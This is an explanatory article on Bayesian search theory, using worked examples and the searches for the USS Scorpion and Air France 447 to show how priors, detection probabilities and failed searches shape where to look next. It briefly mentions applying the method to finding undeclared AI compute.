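# Bayesian search for lost objects: the Scorpion, Air France 447 and MH370, and what failed searches for undeclared AI compute can show

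## How does finding nothing change the map?

Bayesian search is a way to find a lost object when its position is uncertain and any search may miss it. Searchers divide the region into cells and give each cell a probability of holding the object. They look where the chance of a find is best, and if they find nothing, they revise every probability and plan again. *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft* (Keller, 2015) reduces this to two steps: building a weighted map from everything known about the loss, then searching and, if the search fails, revising the map to plan the next attempt. The method guided the searches that found the submarine USS Scorpion in 1968 and the wreck of Air France Flight 447 in 2011, and the U.S. Coast Guard uses it routinely for people and boats missing at sea. Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014, is still missing. The same reasoning would apply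 to inspectors looking for undeclared compute (AI chips or data centers that a party to an agreement was obliged to report and did not), but the compute may not exist, and if it does, its owner may be hiding it.

Search theory grew out of hunting submarines. In 1942 the U.S. Navy had a new Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, led by the physicist Philip Morse, working on the German threat in the Atlantic. According to Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986), the group already had many of the basic concepts by that spring. The mathematician Bernard Koopman joined in 1943 and was assigned, with a few colleagues, to combine the scattered results into one theory. Their report, *Search and Screening*, appeared in 1946 and was classified as secret. Koopman's *The Theory of Search* (1957) completed a series of three papers that made the theory public while the Navy's report was still confidential.

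A submarine in wartime moves and hides. Much of search theory deals with an easier case that *Review of Search Theory* (Frost and Stone, 2001) calls one-sided, in which the object neither chooses its place to affect the search nor reacts to the searchers. The search for a wreck on the seabed is a clear example, and the rest of the arithmetic here assumes a stationary object like the wreck.

### The update

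A probability map divides the region into cells and assigns a probability to each. The probabilities before a search result are the prior, and the probabilities updated with that result are the posterior. The posterior from one search becomes the prior for the next.

Detection probability, written d, is the chance that a search would find the object if the object were in the place searched. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a plain-language guide for rescue planners, gives the example of an aircraft with a 75 percent chance of spotting an eight-person raft. That chance depends on the aircraft, the type of raft and the weather, and it is the same whether or not there is a raft below.

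Coverage is the share of the prior probability that lies in the places searched. (The Coast Guard calls this "probability of containment" and uses "coverage" for the ratio of effort to area.) When d is the same throughout the area searched, the chance that the search succeeds is coverage times d. A search that covers a tenth of the probability with 90 percent detection has a 9 percent chance of success, and perfect detection would raise that only to 10 percent.

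Now suppose that searchers sweep one cell, with prior p and detection probability d, and find nothing. Either the object is in the cell and they missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or it is somewhere else, which has probability 1 − p. Together these make 1 − pd, the total chance of an empty search. Bayes' rule is to keep the possibilities that fit what happened and rescale them so that they add up to one again. So the cell's new probability is

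p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

For a map with many cells, give each cell i its own prior pᵢ and its own detection probability dᵢ, with dᵢ = 0 wherever nobody looked. Then

posterior for cell i = pᵢ(1 − dᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − dⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the cells. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, used this same formula to account for two years of failed searches.

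Take three cells, A, B and C, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The searchers sweep A with d = 0.8 and find nothing.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Prior × chance of a miss | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Posterior | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 1 |

Cell A has gone from the most probable cell to the least, though it still has one chance in six. B and C have both become more probable, even though nobody has searched them, because the object has to be somewhere and is now less likely to be in A. Dividing by 0.6 scales both up by the same factor, so B is still one and a half times as probable as C, and the search of A doesn't help in choosing between them.

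Frost and Stone work the same calculation on a 30-cell map. A search with a detection probability (d) of 0.78 covers cells holding about half the total probability and finds nothing. The probabilities of all the cells then sum to 59.74 percent, and rescaling them to 100 percent raises one unsearched cell from 6.07 to 10.16 percent.

Some practitioners skip the rescaling. The U.S. Coast Guard guide only subtracts, so a cell that held 60 percent drops to 15 percent after a search with d = 0.75, and the other cells keep their values. With rescaling, the searched cell would hold 27 percent. Skipping the rescaling doesn't affect planning, because dividing every cell by the same number cannot change their order. It also leaves a running total, since the probability removed from the map equals the cumulative chance of success so far, which is 0.4 in the three-cell example.

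### When it pays to go back

If every sweep takes the same effort, the second should go to the cell with the largest product of the probability that the object is there and the probability that a sweep would detect it. With d = 0.8 everywhere, that product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for B, 0.267 for C, and 0.133 for a second sweep of A.

So the searchers sweep B. If they again find nothing, the map becomes 0.278 for A, 0.167 for B and 0.556 for C, and they should sweep C next. If they find nothing there either, the map returns to its starting values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because three equally good sweeps have cut the probability of every cell by the same factor. Together the sweeps had an 80 percent chance of finding the object, but the searchers know no more about which cell holds it than they did on the first day, and the best place to look is A again.

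The whole sequence can be calculated more quickly with the standard formula for repeated independent looks, which Richardson gives. If the object is in the cell, the chance that look number k is the one that detects it is d(1 − d)ᵏ⁻¹. Multiplying this by the cell's prior gives the value of every possible look in advance.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look, d = 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.160 |
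| Second look, d = 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| First look, d = 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Second look, d = 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.063 | 0.042 |

Choosing the largest remaining value each time gives the order A, B, C, A for the good sensor and A, A, B for the poor one. The poor sensor misses 70 percent of the time, so A is still ahead of B after one sweep. If d is below 0.4, the searchers should sweep A again before trying B, because more than 0.3 of A's original 0.5 remains after the first sweep (before rescaling), compared with B's 0.3.

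Differences in terrain can have the same effect. Say the seabed in A is flat and d there is 0.8, while B and C are full of canyons and d is only 0.2. After the first sweep of A finds nothing, A is the least probable cell, at 0.167, but a second sweep there has a 0.133 chance of finding the object, against 0.1 for B and 0.067 for C. Searchers maximize their chance of success by going where they are most likely to find the object, even if it is more likely to be somewhere else.

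All of this assumes that the searches are independent. The U.S. Coast Guard guide combines two searches of the same area, with detection probabilities of 60 and 70 percent, by multiplying their chances of missing the object, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, for a joint detection probability of 88 percent. That multiplication would be wrong if there were a common failure, a single fault such as a dead beacon that makes many sweeps fail together.

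### Dividing up the hours

So far a sweep has been a fixed thing with a fixed d. In practice planners have a number of ship-hours and must decide how to share them out, and d depends on how many hours a cell gets. Stone and colleagues state the problem like this. There are J cells, and p(j) is the probability that the object is in cell j. If the searchers spend zⱼ hours in cell j, the probability of detecting an object that is there is bⱼ(zⱼ). With T hours available in total, choose the hours for each cell so as to maximize

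Σⱼ bⱼ(zⱼ) p(j), subject to Σⱼ zⱼ ≤ T and no zⱼ below zero.

The detection function bⱼ starts at zero, before any searching, and rises toward one as the hours accumulate. For most sensors it rises more and more slowly, because searchers use some of the later hours to cover the same ground again. Each cell has its own function because a sonar that works well over mud may work badly among rocks.

The most common formula for the probability of detection assumes that the searcher wanders through the area without a pattern. Suppose the sensor detects everything within a strip of width W (the "sweep width"), the track has length L and the area has size A. The U.S. Coast Guard guide divides the track into n short pieces, scattered at random. Each piece misses the object with probability 1 − WL/(nA). Multiplying these n probabilities gives the chance that every piece misses, so for large n the probability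 of detection is about 1 − e^(−WL/A). When the swept area WL equals the search area A, this is 63 percent. For the same effort, perfectly spaced parallel tracks with a perfect sensor would give 100 percent, and Koopman's model of a human lookout gives 79 percent. The guide suggests that the random-search curve may be the most realistic in practice, given navigation errors and tired crews.

On the three-cell map, that curve is b(z) = 1 − e^(−z) if one unit of effort sweeps an area equal to one cell. With one unit of total effort, putting it all on A gives a 31.6 percent chance of success, and spreading it evenly over the three cells gives 28.3 percent. The best split is about 0.76 on A, 0.24 on B and nothing on C, which gives 33.0 percent.

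That split puts each bit of effort where it is most likely to find the object. Effort goes first to A, until A's remaining probability has fallen to B's 0.3. The two cells then share the effort, and their remaining probabilities fall together. C gets nothing until both have fallen to 0.2, which takes about 1.32 units. If the one-unit search fails, the posterior is 0.35 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.30 for C, so an optimal search that finds nothing flattens the map. The same thing happens on a smooth map. For an object whose position follows a bell-shaped distribution around a point, Koopman's solution puts all the effort inside a disk, most heavily at the center, and the disk widens as more hours become available. Richardson notes that a series of expanding, overlapping searches can approximate such a plan, and that returning to high-probability areas is typical of optimal search in a great many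 situations.

If the object is stationary and searching has diminishing returns, a series of small searches, each optimal for the map as revised after the last, has the same total chance of success as a single optimal search using the same total hours. This is useful because people running a real search don't know in advance how many seasons the money will last.

Real ships cannot follow the ideal plan because they need time to move between cells and they search in rectangles. Frost and Stone report that this makes little difference for a bell-shaped distribution, where searching the best single rectangle evenly comes within 3 percent of the ideal plan's probability of success.

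### Where the first map comes from

Searchers build priors like 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from information about the loss. That information is usually contradictory, and averaging it into a single story produces one that nobody believes, so Stone and colleagues sort it into scenarios. Each scenario is a self-consistent account of how the object was lost, with its own map and a weight for its credibility. The prior is the weighted sum of these maps. The weights are judgments, and statisticians dispute how far such subjective probabilities should be trusted.

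Suppose there are two accounts of how a ship sank. In one, a fire stopped it early in its voyage. In the other, it sailed on for some hours and sank in a storm.

| | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Storm | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Mixed prior | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

An empty search then changes the weights on the accounts of what happened on board, as well as the probabilities of the cells. A sweep of A with d = 0.8 had a 44 percent chance of finding nothing if the fire account is true, and an 84 percent chance if the storm account is true. Multiplying these chances by the old weights and rescaling lowers the fire account's weight from 0.6 to 0.44 and raises the storm account's from 0.4 to 0.56, so the storm is now the more likely account.

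Mixing suits rival accounts, only one of which can be true. When evidence bears on every account, the probability at each place on the map is instead multiplied by how well that place fits the evidence. Stone and colleagues mixed in a map based on how bodies had drifted from the Air France crash, but they say that in retrospect multiplying by it would have been more appropriate.

These calculations get clumsy on a grid, so search planners often use weighted points called particles, each of which is one place where the object might be. For the three-cell map, a planner could use 1,000 particles, with 500 in A, 300 in B and 200 in C, and give each a weight of 0.001. After the empty sweep, the planner multiplies every weight in A by 0.2 and leaves the others alone. The weights in A now add up to 0.1, as in the first table, and dividing every weight by the new total of 0.6 gives the posterior.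 Stone and colleagues used 75,000 particles and drew a grid over them only for display.

The advantage is that each particle can have its own detection probability, depending for example on how close the ship's track came to it, whereas a cell would lump near and far positions together. A particle can also represent more than a position. Frost and Stone explain that in the Coast Guard's older planning software, each of up to 20,000 simulated objects had its own time and place of accident, type of craft, drift path, and probability that all searching so far would have missed it.

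### Two assumptions

The update formula is a theorem, but it depends on two inputs that the searchers must supply. The calculation gives no sign when those inputs are wrong.

One assumption is that the object is somewhere on the map. Rescaling makes the cells' probabilities add up to one after every failed search, so probability taken from one cell can only go to other cells. Stone and colleagues assigned probability 1 to the Air France wreck being inside a circle with a radius of 40 nautical miles, and cut off any part of a scenario map that fell outside it. If the wreck had been 41 nautical miles from the center, no number of failed searches could have moved any probability to its location.

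The three-cell map shows how easy this error can be to miss. If searchers sweep all three cells twice with d = 0.8 and find nothing, the map returns to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If they had set aside 5 percent at the start for "none of these," the same six empty sweeps would have raised it to 57 percent. The U.S. Coast Guard guide offers another way to spot the problem. Its running total would stand at 96 percent with nothing found, and the guide advises planners that a high total without a find may mean that they are looking in the wrong place.

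The other assumption is that the searchers know d. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) states that the theory assumes the detection function has been correctly derived from physics or reliably estimated from repeated tests. Hong shows that even then, the plan that is best according to the map may not be the best in fact. The one-unit plan above had a 33 percent chance of success according to the map, but if the object was in C, which got no effort, the plan's true chance was zero. Hong also proves that the true detection probability of an optimal plan approaches one as the search continues without limit. This is reassuring only if the map includes the object's position and the detection function is right.

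Wreck-hunters can rarely run repeated tests. Stone and colleagues had to rely partly on judgment to estimate how likely their sensors were to detect the wreck, and they capped every estimate at 0.9 because figures from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. Frost and Stone think it almost certain that detection estimates for past rescue searches were too high, because they assumed perfect search patterns around objects that were drifting. If d is set too high, searchers abandon good cells too soon. If the true d for the first sweep of A was 0.4 instead of 0.8, A and B should both have ended at 0.375, but the searchers' map put A at 0.167. If the sensor was not working, d was zero and the map should not have changed.

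## Why did the Scorpion take five months to find when the map was nearly right?

The USS Scorpion, a nuclear-powered attack submarine, sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The U.S. Navy's research ship Mizar found the wreck on 28 October, nearly five months after leaving port to look for it. Richardson and Stone (1971), in *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion*, report that the wreck lay within 260 yards of the map cell that had the highest probability before the search. Keller lists the operation first among the successes of Bayesian search. Despite the good map, the search was slow, mostly because the sonar was poor, the camera saw only a narrow strip, and the searchers set aside an early clue.

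### Locating the sound

According to an article the U.S. Naval Institute published some thirty years later, the Scorpion's radioman sent a last message on the evening of 21 May. He gave a position about 250 miles southwest of the Azores and said the submarine would arrive in Norfolk, Virginia, on 27 May. When it failed to arrive, it could have been anywhere along a route that Keller puts at about 2,500 nautical miles. The final search area measured 12 by 10 nautical miles.

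Most of that narrowing came from recordings of underwater sound. Brundage (1988), in *NRL's Deep Sea Floor Search ERA*, explains that temperature and pressure create a channel about 1,000 meters down where sound travels slowest. Sound bends toward this channel and stays in it, so hydrophones (underwater microphones) can pick up a loud noise at very long range. The Navy's secret hydrophone network and some civilian stations had recorded an explosion on 22 May, followed by crushing sounds like those from the submarine Thresher when it sank in 1963. The sounds lasted a little over three minutes in all.

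A recording from one station shows when a noise arrived but not where it came from. If two stations record the same noise, the difference between their arrival times puts the source somewhere on a curve. A third station adds a second curve, and the source lies where the two cross. Sound travels at about 1,500 meters a second in seawater, so an error of one second in a time difference moves the curve by at least 750 meters. In SOFAR's *The Scorpion gets Stung*, a page of recollections from a listening station in Bermuda, Miles Mayall describes working through the night on the recordings with a colleague, Gordon Hamilton. They got timings from the Canary Islands by radio, and the station took about a week to settle the position.

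The Navy combined the recordings with the submarine's presumed track and speed, and marked an area of "special interest" about 400 miles southwest of the Azores. Mizar sailed on 2 June. The stretch of route to be searched shrank from 2,500 nautical miles to 12, a factor of about 200, and the acoustic work behind that reduction began before anyone had drawn a probability map.

### Nine scenarios

*Search & research* (Samuelson, 2017), an interview with Lawrence Stone, describes how the map came about. John Craven, who ran the analysis group for the search, called in Henry Richardson, who later wrote *Search Theory*. Richardson brought Stone, who had finished his doctorate in mathematics the year before. Both worked for a consulting firm, Daniel H. Wagner Associates. (Keller's talk lists the Scorpion in the search background of Metron, a firm spun off from Wagner Associates in 1984.) Craven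 and Frank Andrews, a retired submarine captain, described scenarios for the loss, which Richardson was to turn into a map. Craven told Stone to fly to the Azores the next evening and join Mizar, which was already searching.

The hydrophones had located a noise, but how far the wreck could be from it, and in which direction, depended on what the submarine was doing at the time. Accounts of that still differed after the wreck was found. Craven thought a torpedo had started up by accident and the captain had turned the submarine around to disarm it, so the Scorpion was heading east, away from home, when the torpedo exploded. The admiral in charge of the Atlantic submarine force thought water had come in through the trash-disposal unit while the submarine was near the surface. A Navy panel of structural experts preferred an explosion in the main battery. The panel also found a faint sound, possibly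 from the Scorpion, about 22 minutes before the first one the Navy had recognized. At 10 knots a submarine covers 3.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the width of the final search area. The Navy's court of inquiry never settled on a cause.

Before the search, there were nine scenarios, each weighted by its credibility. Richardson and Stone say that other people supplied both the scenarios and the weights. Richardson and Stone turned them into probabilities by Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random sampling). In such a simulation, a computer picks a scenario at random, choosing the more credible ones more often. It then draws a value for everything the scenario leaves uncertain, such as the submarine's heading and speed, and adds a mark to the map cell where the wreck would have come to rest. After thousands of repetitions, each cell's share of the marks is its prior probability.

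*Early maritime applications of particle filtering* (Richardson, Stone and colleagues, 2003) gives the Scorpion as an example of a search whose probability map did not follow a bell-shaped distribution. Analysts therefore could not use Koopman's solution of a widening disk around one central point, and had to track the probability in each cell. The weights were the least well-founded part of the calculation. Almost twenty years later, Richardson still listed building a prior from conflicting opinions as an unsolved problem in the field.

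### Keeping score while finding nothing

The analysts tracked progress with two measures that the Navy had first used in 1966 in the search for a hydrogen bomb lost in the Mediterranean near Palomares, Spain. Mizar also took part in that search, but the submersible Alvin found the bomb, just outside the area Mizar was covering.

Local effectiveness probability, or LEP, belongs to a single cell. It is the chance that all the searching so far would have found the object if the object were in that cell. For independent sweeps with detection probabilities d₁, d₂ and so on,

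LEP = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

Search effectiveness probability, or SEP, belongs to the whole operation. It is the average of the LEPs, weighted by the prior:

SEP = Σᵢ pᵢ × LEPᵢ

Suppose searchers on the three-cell map from the previous section have swept A twice and B once, with d = 0.8 each time, and found nothing.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| LEP | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0 | |
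| Prior × LEP | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.72 (SEP) |
| Posterior | 0.071 | 0.214 | 0.714 | 1 |

The posterior for each cell is its prior times (1 − LEP), divided by (1 − SEP), which is the usual update applied to all the sweeps at once. An analyst who keeps a list of LEPs can therefore update the map at any time. This simple calculation mattered in 1968, because Stone had only a book of mathematical tables, a slide rule and a small desktop calculator aboard Mizar. He spent seven weeks at sea advising on where to search, and then a series of colleagues from Wagner Associates took over. Richardson and Stone report that the analysts computed LEPs frequently on the ship, recommended search areas from the updated map, and used SEP to measure the operation's overall progress.

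An LEP depends only on the sensors and where they went, so someone who distrusts the scenarios can still accept it. SEP also depends on the scenarios. It is the same quantity as the running total in the U.S. Coast Guard guide. If SEP is high and nothing has been found, the reason could be a bad map, overrated sensors or bad luck.

Hong shows that the best plan for a map that blends several scenarios can have a lower true chance of success than a combination of the best plans for the separate scenarios. In the fire and storm example from the previous section, the best plan for the blended map used one unit of effort and put none of it on C. If the searchers instead spend 0.6 of the unit on the best plan for the fire account and 0.4 on the best plan for the storm account, C gets about 0.07. That raises the chance of finding the object from zero to 7 percent if it is in C. According to the blended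 map, it lowers the overall chance only from 33.0 to 32.3 percent. With nine scenarios and weights that nobody could check, such a small loss would have been worth accepting to protect against wrong weights.

### What Mizar could see

Mizar towed its instruments in an aluminum frame, called a "fish," at the end of a 20,000-foot armored cable. The fish flew about 30 feet above the seabed at roughly one knot, in water more than 11,000 feet deep. It carried three main sensors. A magnetometer measured disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, such as those a steel hull makes. A side-looking sonar sent pulses of sound to each side and recorded the echoes. A wide-angle camera with strobe lights photographed a circle of seabed 100 feet across every 30 seconds.

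Stone told Samuelson that the camera was the only instrument that worked well, but its range was short. At one knot, photographing a square nautical mile in strips 100 feet wide takes about 61 hours, so the whole 12-by-10 area would take about 7,300 hours, or ten months of continuous towing. The strips could have been somewhat further apart, because the wreck and its debris were larger than a single photograph. Mizar's cameras took 119,000 photographs, plus up to 24,000 more when a second camera was running, and the laboratory put the total area photographed at 12 square miles. That is at most a tenth of the final search area. The film lasted 35 hours, and the crew could not see any pictures until they had hauled up the fish and developed them.

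Sonar should have made up for this, because it looks sideways. If it had reliably covered a strip 600 yards wide, one pass over the whole area would have taken about 17 days. But Stone remembered the side-looking sonar as particularly poor. The Naval Research Laboratory had already had trouble with sonar in the search for the Thresher in 1963, when so many rocks returned echoes that nobody could pick out the submarine. According to Brundage, side-looking sonar first provided a definitive clue in a deep search in 1969, the year after the Scorpion was found. The magnetometer had a better record. In 1964 the team had generally switched on the cameras over the Thresher only when the magnetometer registered something. But magnetic rock could cause false readings.

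The crew also had to work out where the fish was. The ship got its position from satellites and located the fish by timing its acoustic signals at three hydrophones on the hull. For a systematic search, the crew added transponders on the seabed as fixed reference points. Even so, Stone recalled that they had trouble navigating the fish. Errors in the plotted positions affect the LEPs because they can make a gap between two tracks look like searched seabed.

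Searchers who overestimate how well a sensor detects the target give up on promising cells too soon. This may have happened in the search for the Scorpion, if the analysts assumed the sonar had ruled out areas that it had not.

Andrews knew from experience how easy it was to miss a submarine at close range. In 1964 he dived to the Thresher in the Navy's deep-sea craft Trieste II, with Mizar directing it from above. Mizar's crew told him he had reached the wreck, but he could see nothing. He had the pilot set down and asked the ship to take more position readings and average them. The averages kept converging on the same spot. The Trieste was sitting on a section of the Thresher's hull, with its window facing out past the end.

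### The bent metal

Early in the operation, one of Mizar's photographs showed a bent piece of sheet metal on the seabed. The magnetometer recorded a signal in that area like one from a man-made object, but it came from an outcrop of magnetic rock, and the searchers found no other magnetic anomalies. Nobody could prove that the metal was from the Scorpion, and Mizar went on to search other areas. After months of finding nothing, the searchers returned to the area around the metal. Within a few days, the magnetometer gave the right kind of signal and the sonar showed an object standing clear of the bottom. The developed film showed a large section of hull.

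Brundage, a member of the laboratory's deep-sea search team, thinks that the metal deserved a much higher value than it got, and that as a result "five months were wasted." He calls the valuing of clues a major weakness of the analysts' methods. His figure is a little too high, since only 148 days passed between Mizar's departure and the discovery, and the crew needed some of them to find the metal. His criticism of the methods is stronger, because LEP and SEP are designed for searches that find nothing. A piece of metal that might be from the wreck is neither a find nor an empty sweep, so someone has to judge how much weight to give it.

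Searchers can use Bayes' rule to account for such a clue if they estimate one more number, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue would be if the wreck were nearby than if it were elsewhere. They multiply the odds that the wreck is nearby by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose the area around the metal had a prior probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If searchers thought stray metal was common on the Atlantic floor, they might have set the ratio at 3, which would have raised the probability to 25 percent. If they thought it was rare, they might have set the ratio at 20, which would have raised the probability to 69 percent.

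By the same rule, searching everywhere except the area around the metal and finding nothing multiplies the odds on that area by 1/(1 − L), where L is the LEP in the other places, assumed to be the same in each. If the true likelihood ratio was 20, one photograph of the metal raised the odds as much as an empty search of the rest of the map with an LEP of 95 percent. If the ratio was 3, the equivalent LEP was 67 percent. The photographs that found nothing had far less effect on their own. If the camera had covered a tenth of the remaining area perfectly, it would have multiplied the odds by only 1.1.

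The searchers in 1968 did not know that the metal was close to the wreck. It could have been thrown overboard from another ship, and the lack of a strong magnetometer signal was evidence against a large steel hull nearby, so giving the clue a low value was defensible. Still, when the searchers did go back, they needed only a few days. In a search this long, even a one-in-four chance of success would have justified a week of ship time.

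The laboratory had already photographed part of a wreck without recognizing it, during the search for the Thresher. In June 1963, in the first year of that search, its fish photographed some nondescript debris. The team learned only later that the debris had been sticking out of the Thresher's sail, the tower on top of the hull.

False clues also remained a difficulty for the theory, and in 1986 Richardson named false targets as an area with many unsolved problems. The software that he and Stone helped to develop in the 1970s does at least let an analyst enter a judgment about a clue. Richardson and colleagues describe its central step as multiplying the prior at each point by the probability of the sensor's response if the target were there. A response can be either a detection or a failure to detect. The analyst would still have had to supply that probability for the Scorpion's metal.

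### What led to the wreck?

The Scorpion is often presented as a case where one empty sweep after another refined the map until it pointed to the wreck. The famous figure of 260 yards does not support this. It is the distance from the wreck to the cell that was most probable *before* the search, so it is a point in favor of the scenarios and the acoustic fix, and says nothing about how good the updates were. (In Samuelson's interview the distance has shrunk to 200 yards. Either way, the wording suggests that the wreck was just outside the favorite cell.)

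If the cells were a nautical mile square, the most probable cell on the prior map and a margin of 260 yards around it cover about 1.6 of the 120 square nautical miles in the final area. A random guess would have come as close about one time in 77. That is good evidence that the map was better than chance inside the area, though it comes from a single, famously successful search. The scenarios also don't account for all of the map's accuracy. They were built around the hydrophone recordings, so any sensible map would probably have peaked near the acoustic fix.

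The accuracy of the prior makes the delay harder to explain. On the same assumption about cell size, Mizar could have photographed the most likely cell and its eight neighbors in about 23 days of towing. At one every 30 seconds, the 119,000 photographs took about 41 days of towing, which was enough to cover the most promising part of the area, though not all of it. Some of the effort must have gone elsewhere, or the ship passed close to the wreck and missed it. The search also began before the map existed, and the poor sonar and uncertain navigation would have made it hard to tell which cells had been cleared.

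Updating did influence the search. Richardson and Stone say that the analysts based their recommendations on the updated map, and without LEPs the monthly change of scientific staff could easily have led the ship to search the same ground twice by mistake. But an empty sweep near the most probable cell would have lowered that cell's probability and sent the ship elsewhere. The updates could bring it back only after enough searching in other areas, and an overestimated LEP near the wreck would have delayed its return further.

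In its own 1968 account, which Brundage reprints, the laboratory describes the decisive move as a return to the vicinity of the metal. The analysts' map may have favored the same area by then, so the account doesn't prove that the metal alone was responsible. The wreck was near both the metal and the area the prior favored, so the two pointed to roughly the same place and should count for more together than either does separately. If the area around the metal already had a prior of 20 percent, even the skeptical likelihood ratio of 3 would have raised it to 43 percent before Mizar searched anywhere else.

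## Why was Air France 447 missed for two years, and what changed in 2011?

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, disappeared over the Atlantic early on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. An underwater vehicle photographed the wreck on 3 April 2011, about 6.5 nautical miles from the last position the aircraft had sent. Three weeks after the crash, a ship towing a hydrophone had passed that spot twice, and its crew had heard nothing. The searchers had very good sonar but used it in the wrong places in 2009 and 2010, whereas the search for the Scorpion had a good map and poor sonar.

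### The circle

The aircraft was out of radar range, but it sent its GPS position by satellite every ten minutes, the last time at 02:10:34 UTC. It also sent maintenance messages, which stopped at 02:14:26. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reasoned that another message should have followed within a minute, so the flight had ended at most 280 seconds after the last position. The aircraft could not have gone more than 40 nautical miles in that time, so the wreck had to lie within that distance of the last position, an area of about 17,000 square kilometers of ocean above the Mid-Atlantic Ridge.

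BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) describes a confused first week. Aircraft began searching on 1 June, and on the second day one crew reported that visibility had dropped to two nautical miles. Brazil's defense minister announced that searchers had spotted a seat and traces of fuel, but the pieces that ships recovered were not from the flight. Searchers found the first real debris and bodies on the sixth day, 38 nautical miles north of the last position. The debris and bodies had been drifting for five days by then, and none of the search aircraft had dropped buoys designed to measure the currents.

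Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon that, once wet, gave off a high-pitched pulse about once a second. The pulses carry two or three kilometers, and the water there is about three kilometers deep on average, so listening from the surface was no use. Two tugs towed U.S. Navy hydrophones deep underwater, on parallel lines about 2.6 kilometers apart, mostly along the aircraft's planned route. A French nuclear submarine, the Emeraude, listened elsewhere. The search went on for 31 days, until 10 July, when the manufacturer expected the batteries to run out, but nobody heard a beacon.

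Sonar was the remaining option, so in August 2009 the French research ship Pourquoi Pas? towed a side-looking sonar over 1,230 square kilometers south of the plane's last known position, but found nothing. The BEA had picked this strip because the hydrophones had not covered it and the seabed was smooth enough for a towed instrument.

### A 95 percent zone

The BEA then estimated that covering the whole circle with sonar would take at least six months. To shorten the search, it asked oceanographers to work out where the floating debris had come from. The BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, gave this account in a note that the forum user TW 843 (2011) reposted in *Undersea search operations to find the wreckage of the A 330*.

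A first committee had already tried this in June 2009. Its members ran computer models of wind and current backward from the places where ships had found bodies and the tail fin, and their answers differed by about 100 kilometers. For the 2010 search the BEA assembled a larger group with more data, including the tracks of 17 fishing buoys that happened to be drifting in the region. *Search of the AF447 wreckage area*, by Ollitrault, Bentamy and colleagues, describes the group's methods. One estimated the currents directly from the buoys, and others used numerical models of the ocean. With each method, the group traced six drifting objects back to the time of the crash and averaged their positions to get one estimate of the crash site. It then took a weighted mean of these sites, estimated the error, and drew a rectangle around the mean that should hold the wreck with 95 percent probability.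 The rectangle covered about 3,000 square kilometers northwest of the last position.

That area was very small given what the group knew. If 95 percent of a bell-shaped distribution fits inside 3,000 square kilometers, its standard deviation is about 12 kilometers in each direction, and a typical miss is about 17 kilometers. Yet Ollitrault and colleagues put the error after five days at about 25 kilometers for the buoy method and 35 to 100 for the ocean models. Averaging several estimates can shrink the error this much, but only if their errors are independent. According to the BEA's chart, the group based the zone on seven estimates, and six were pairs of variants: two versions of one ocean model, two of another, and two settings of the buoy method. All seven also lacked nearby buoy data for the first two days of drift, 1 and 2 June, when the closest buoys were at least 100 kilometers from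 the last position. The estimates could therefore all be wrong for the same reason, much as a common failure can make many sweeps miss together.

The ships reached the area on 2 April 2010 with three Remus underwater vehicles and a towed sonar called Orion. They searched the rectangle, found nothing, and then searched the areas next to it. On 6 May the French defense ministry announced that a new analysis of the Emeraude's recordings had found two signals like those of a beacon. The BEA sent its remaining ship there and spent six days searching 300 square kilometers. The signals were false, and the wreck was 40 nautical miles away. By 24 May the searchers had covered 6,300 square kilometers, more than twice the area of the rectangle, at a cost of 12 million euros.

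### Three scenarios

In July 2010 the BEA asked Metron for a map that used all the evidence, including the failed searches. Stone and colleagues built the prior from three scenarios and weighted them in discussion with the BEA's analysts.

The first scenario, with a weight of 35 percent, spread the probability evenly over the circle. It used only the fact that the aircraft could not have flown more than 40 nautical miles.

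The second, also weighted at 35 percent, came from nine earlier accidents in which an airliner had gone out of control at cruising altitude. The BEA and its Russian counterpart had studied how far each aircraft traveled before it crashed and adjusted the distances to a height of 35,000 feet. All nine had come down within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble began. Metron represented this with a bell-shaped distribution centered on the last known position, with a standard deviation of 8 nautical miles in each direction.

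Two months before the wreckage was found, Hyperveloce (2011) objected in *AF 447 Search to resume*, a thread on a pilots' forum, that nine cases were very few. The objection is fair, because even if 28 percent of such accidents ended more than 20 nautical miles away, nine in a row would still end closer about one time in twenty. But the first scenario spread its probability evenly, which made up for the small sample. The two flight scenarios together put 40 percent of their probability beyond 20 nautical miles, which is more caution than the nine accidents required.

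The third scenario, reverse drift, had a weight of 30 percent. Metron used the bodies that ships had recovered between 6 and 10 June, because there was a tested formula for how wind pushes a body in the water and no good one for pieces of aircraft. The computer drew thousands of points around where the bodies were found and traced each one back in time, hour by hour, using estimated currents and winds with random errors added. The resulting possible crash sites spread far beyond the circle, and Metron discarded those outside it.

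Metron allowed for most of the uncertainty about the currents by giving this scenario a low weight, because the random errors in the simulation were too small to cover it. The errors for currents had a standard deviation of 0.22 knots in each direction, and their correlation over time halved every hour. Errors that change so quickly mostly cancel out. Over five and a half days they would produce a typical miss of about 11 kilometers, far less than the 25 to 100 kilometers that Ollitrault and colleagues reported for their own methods.

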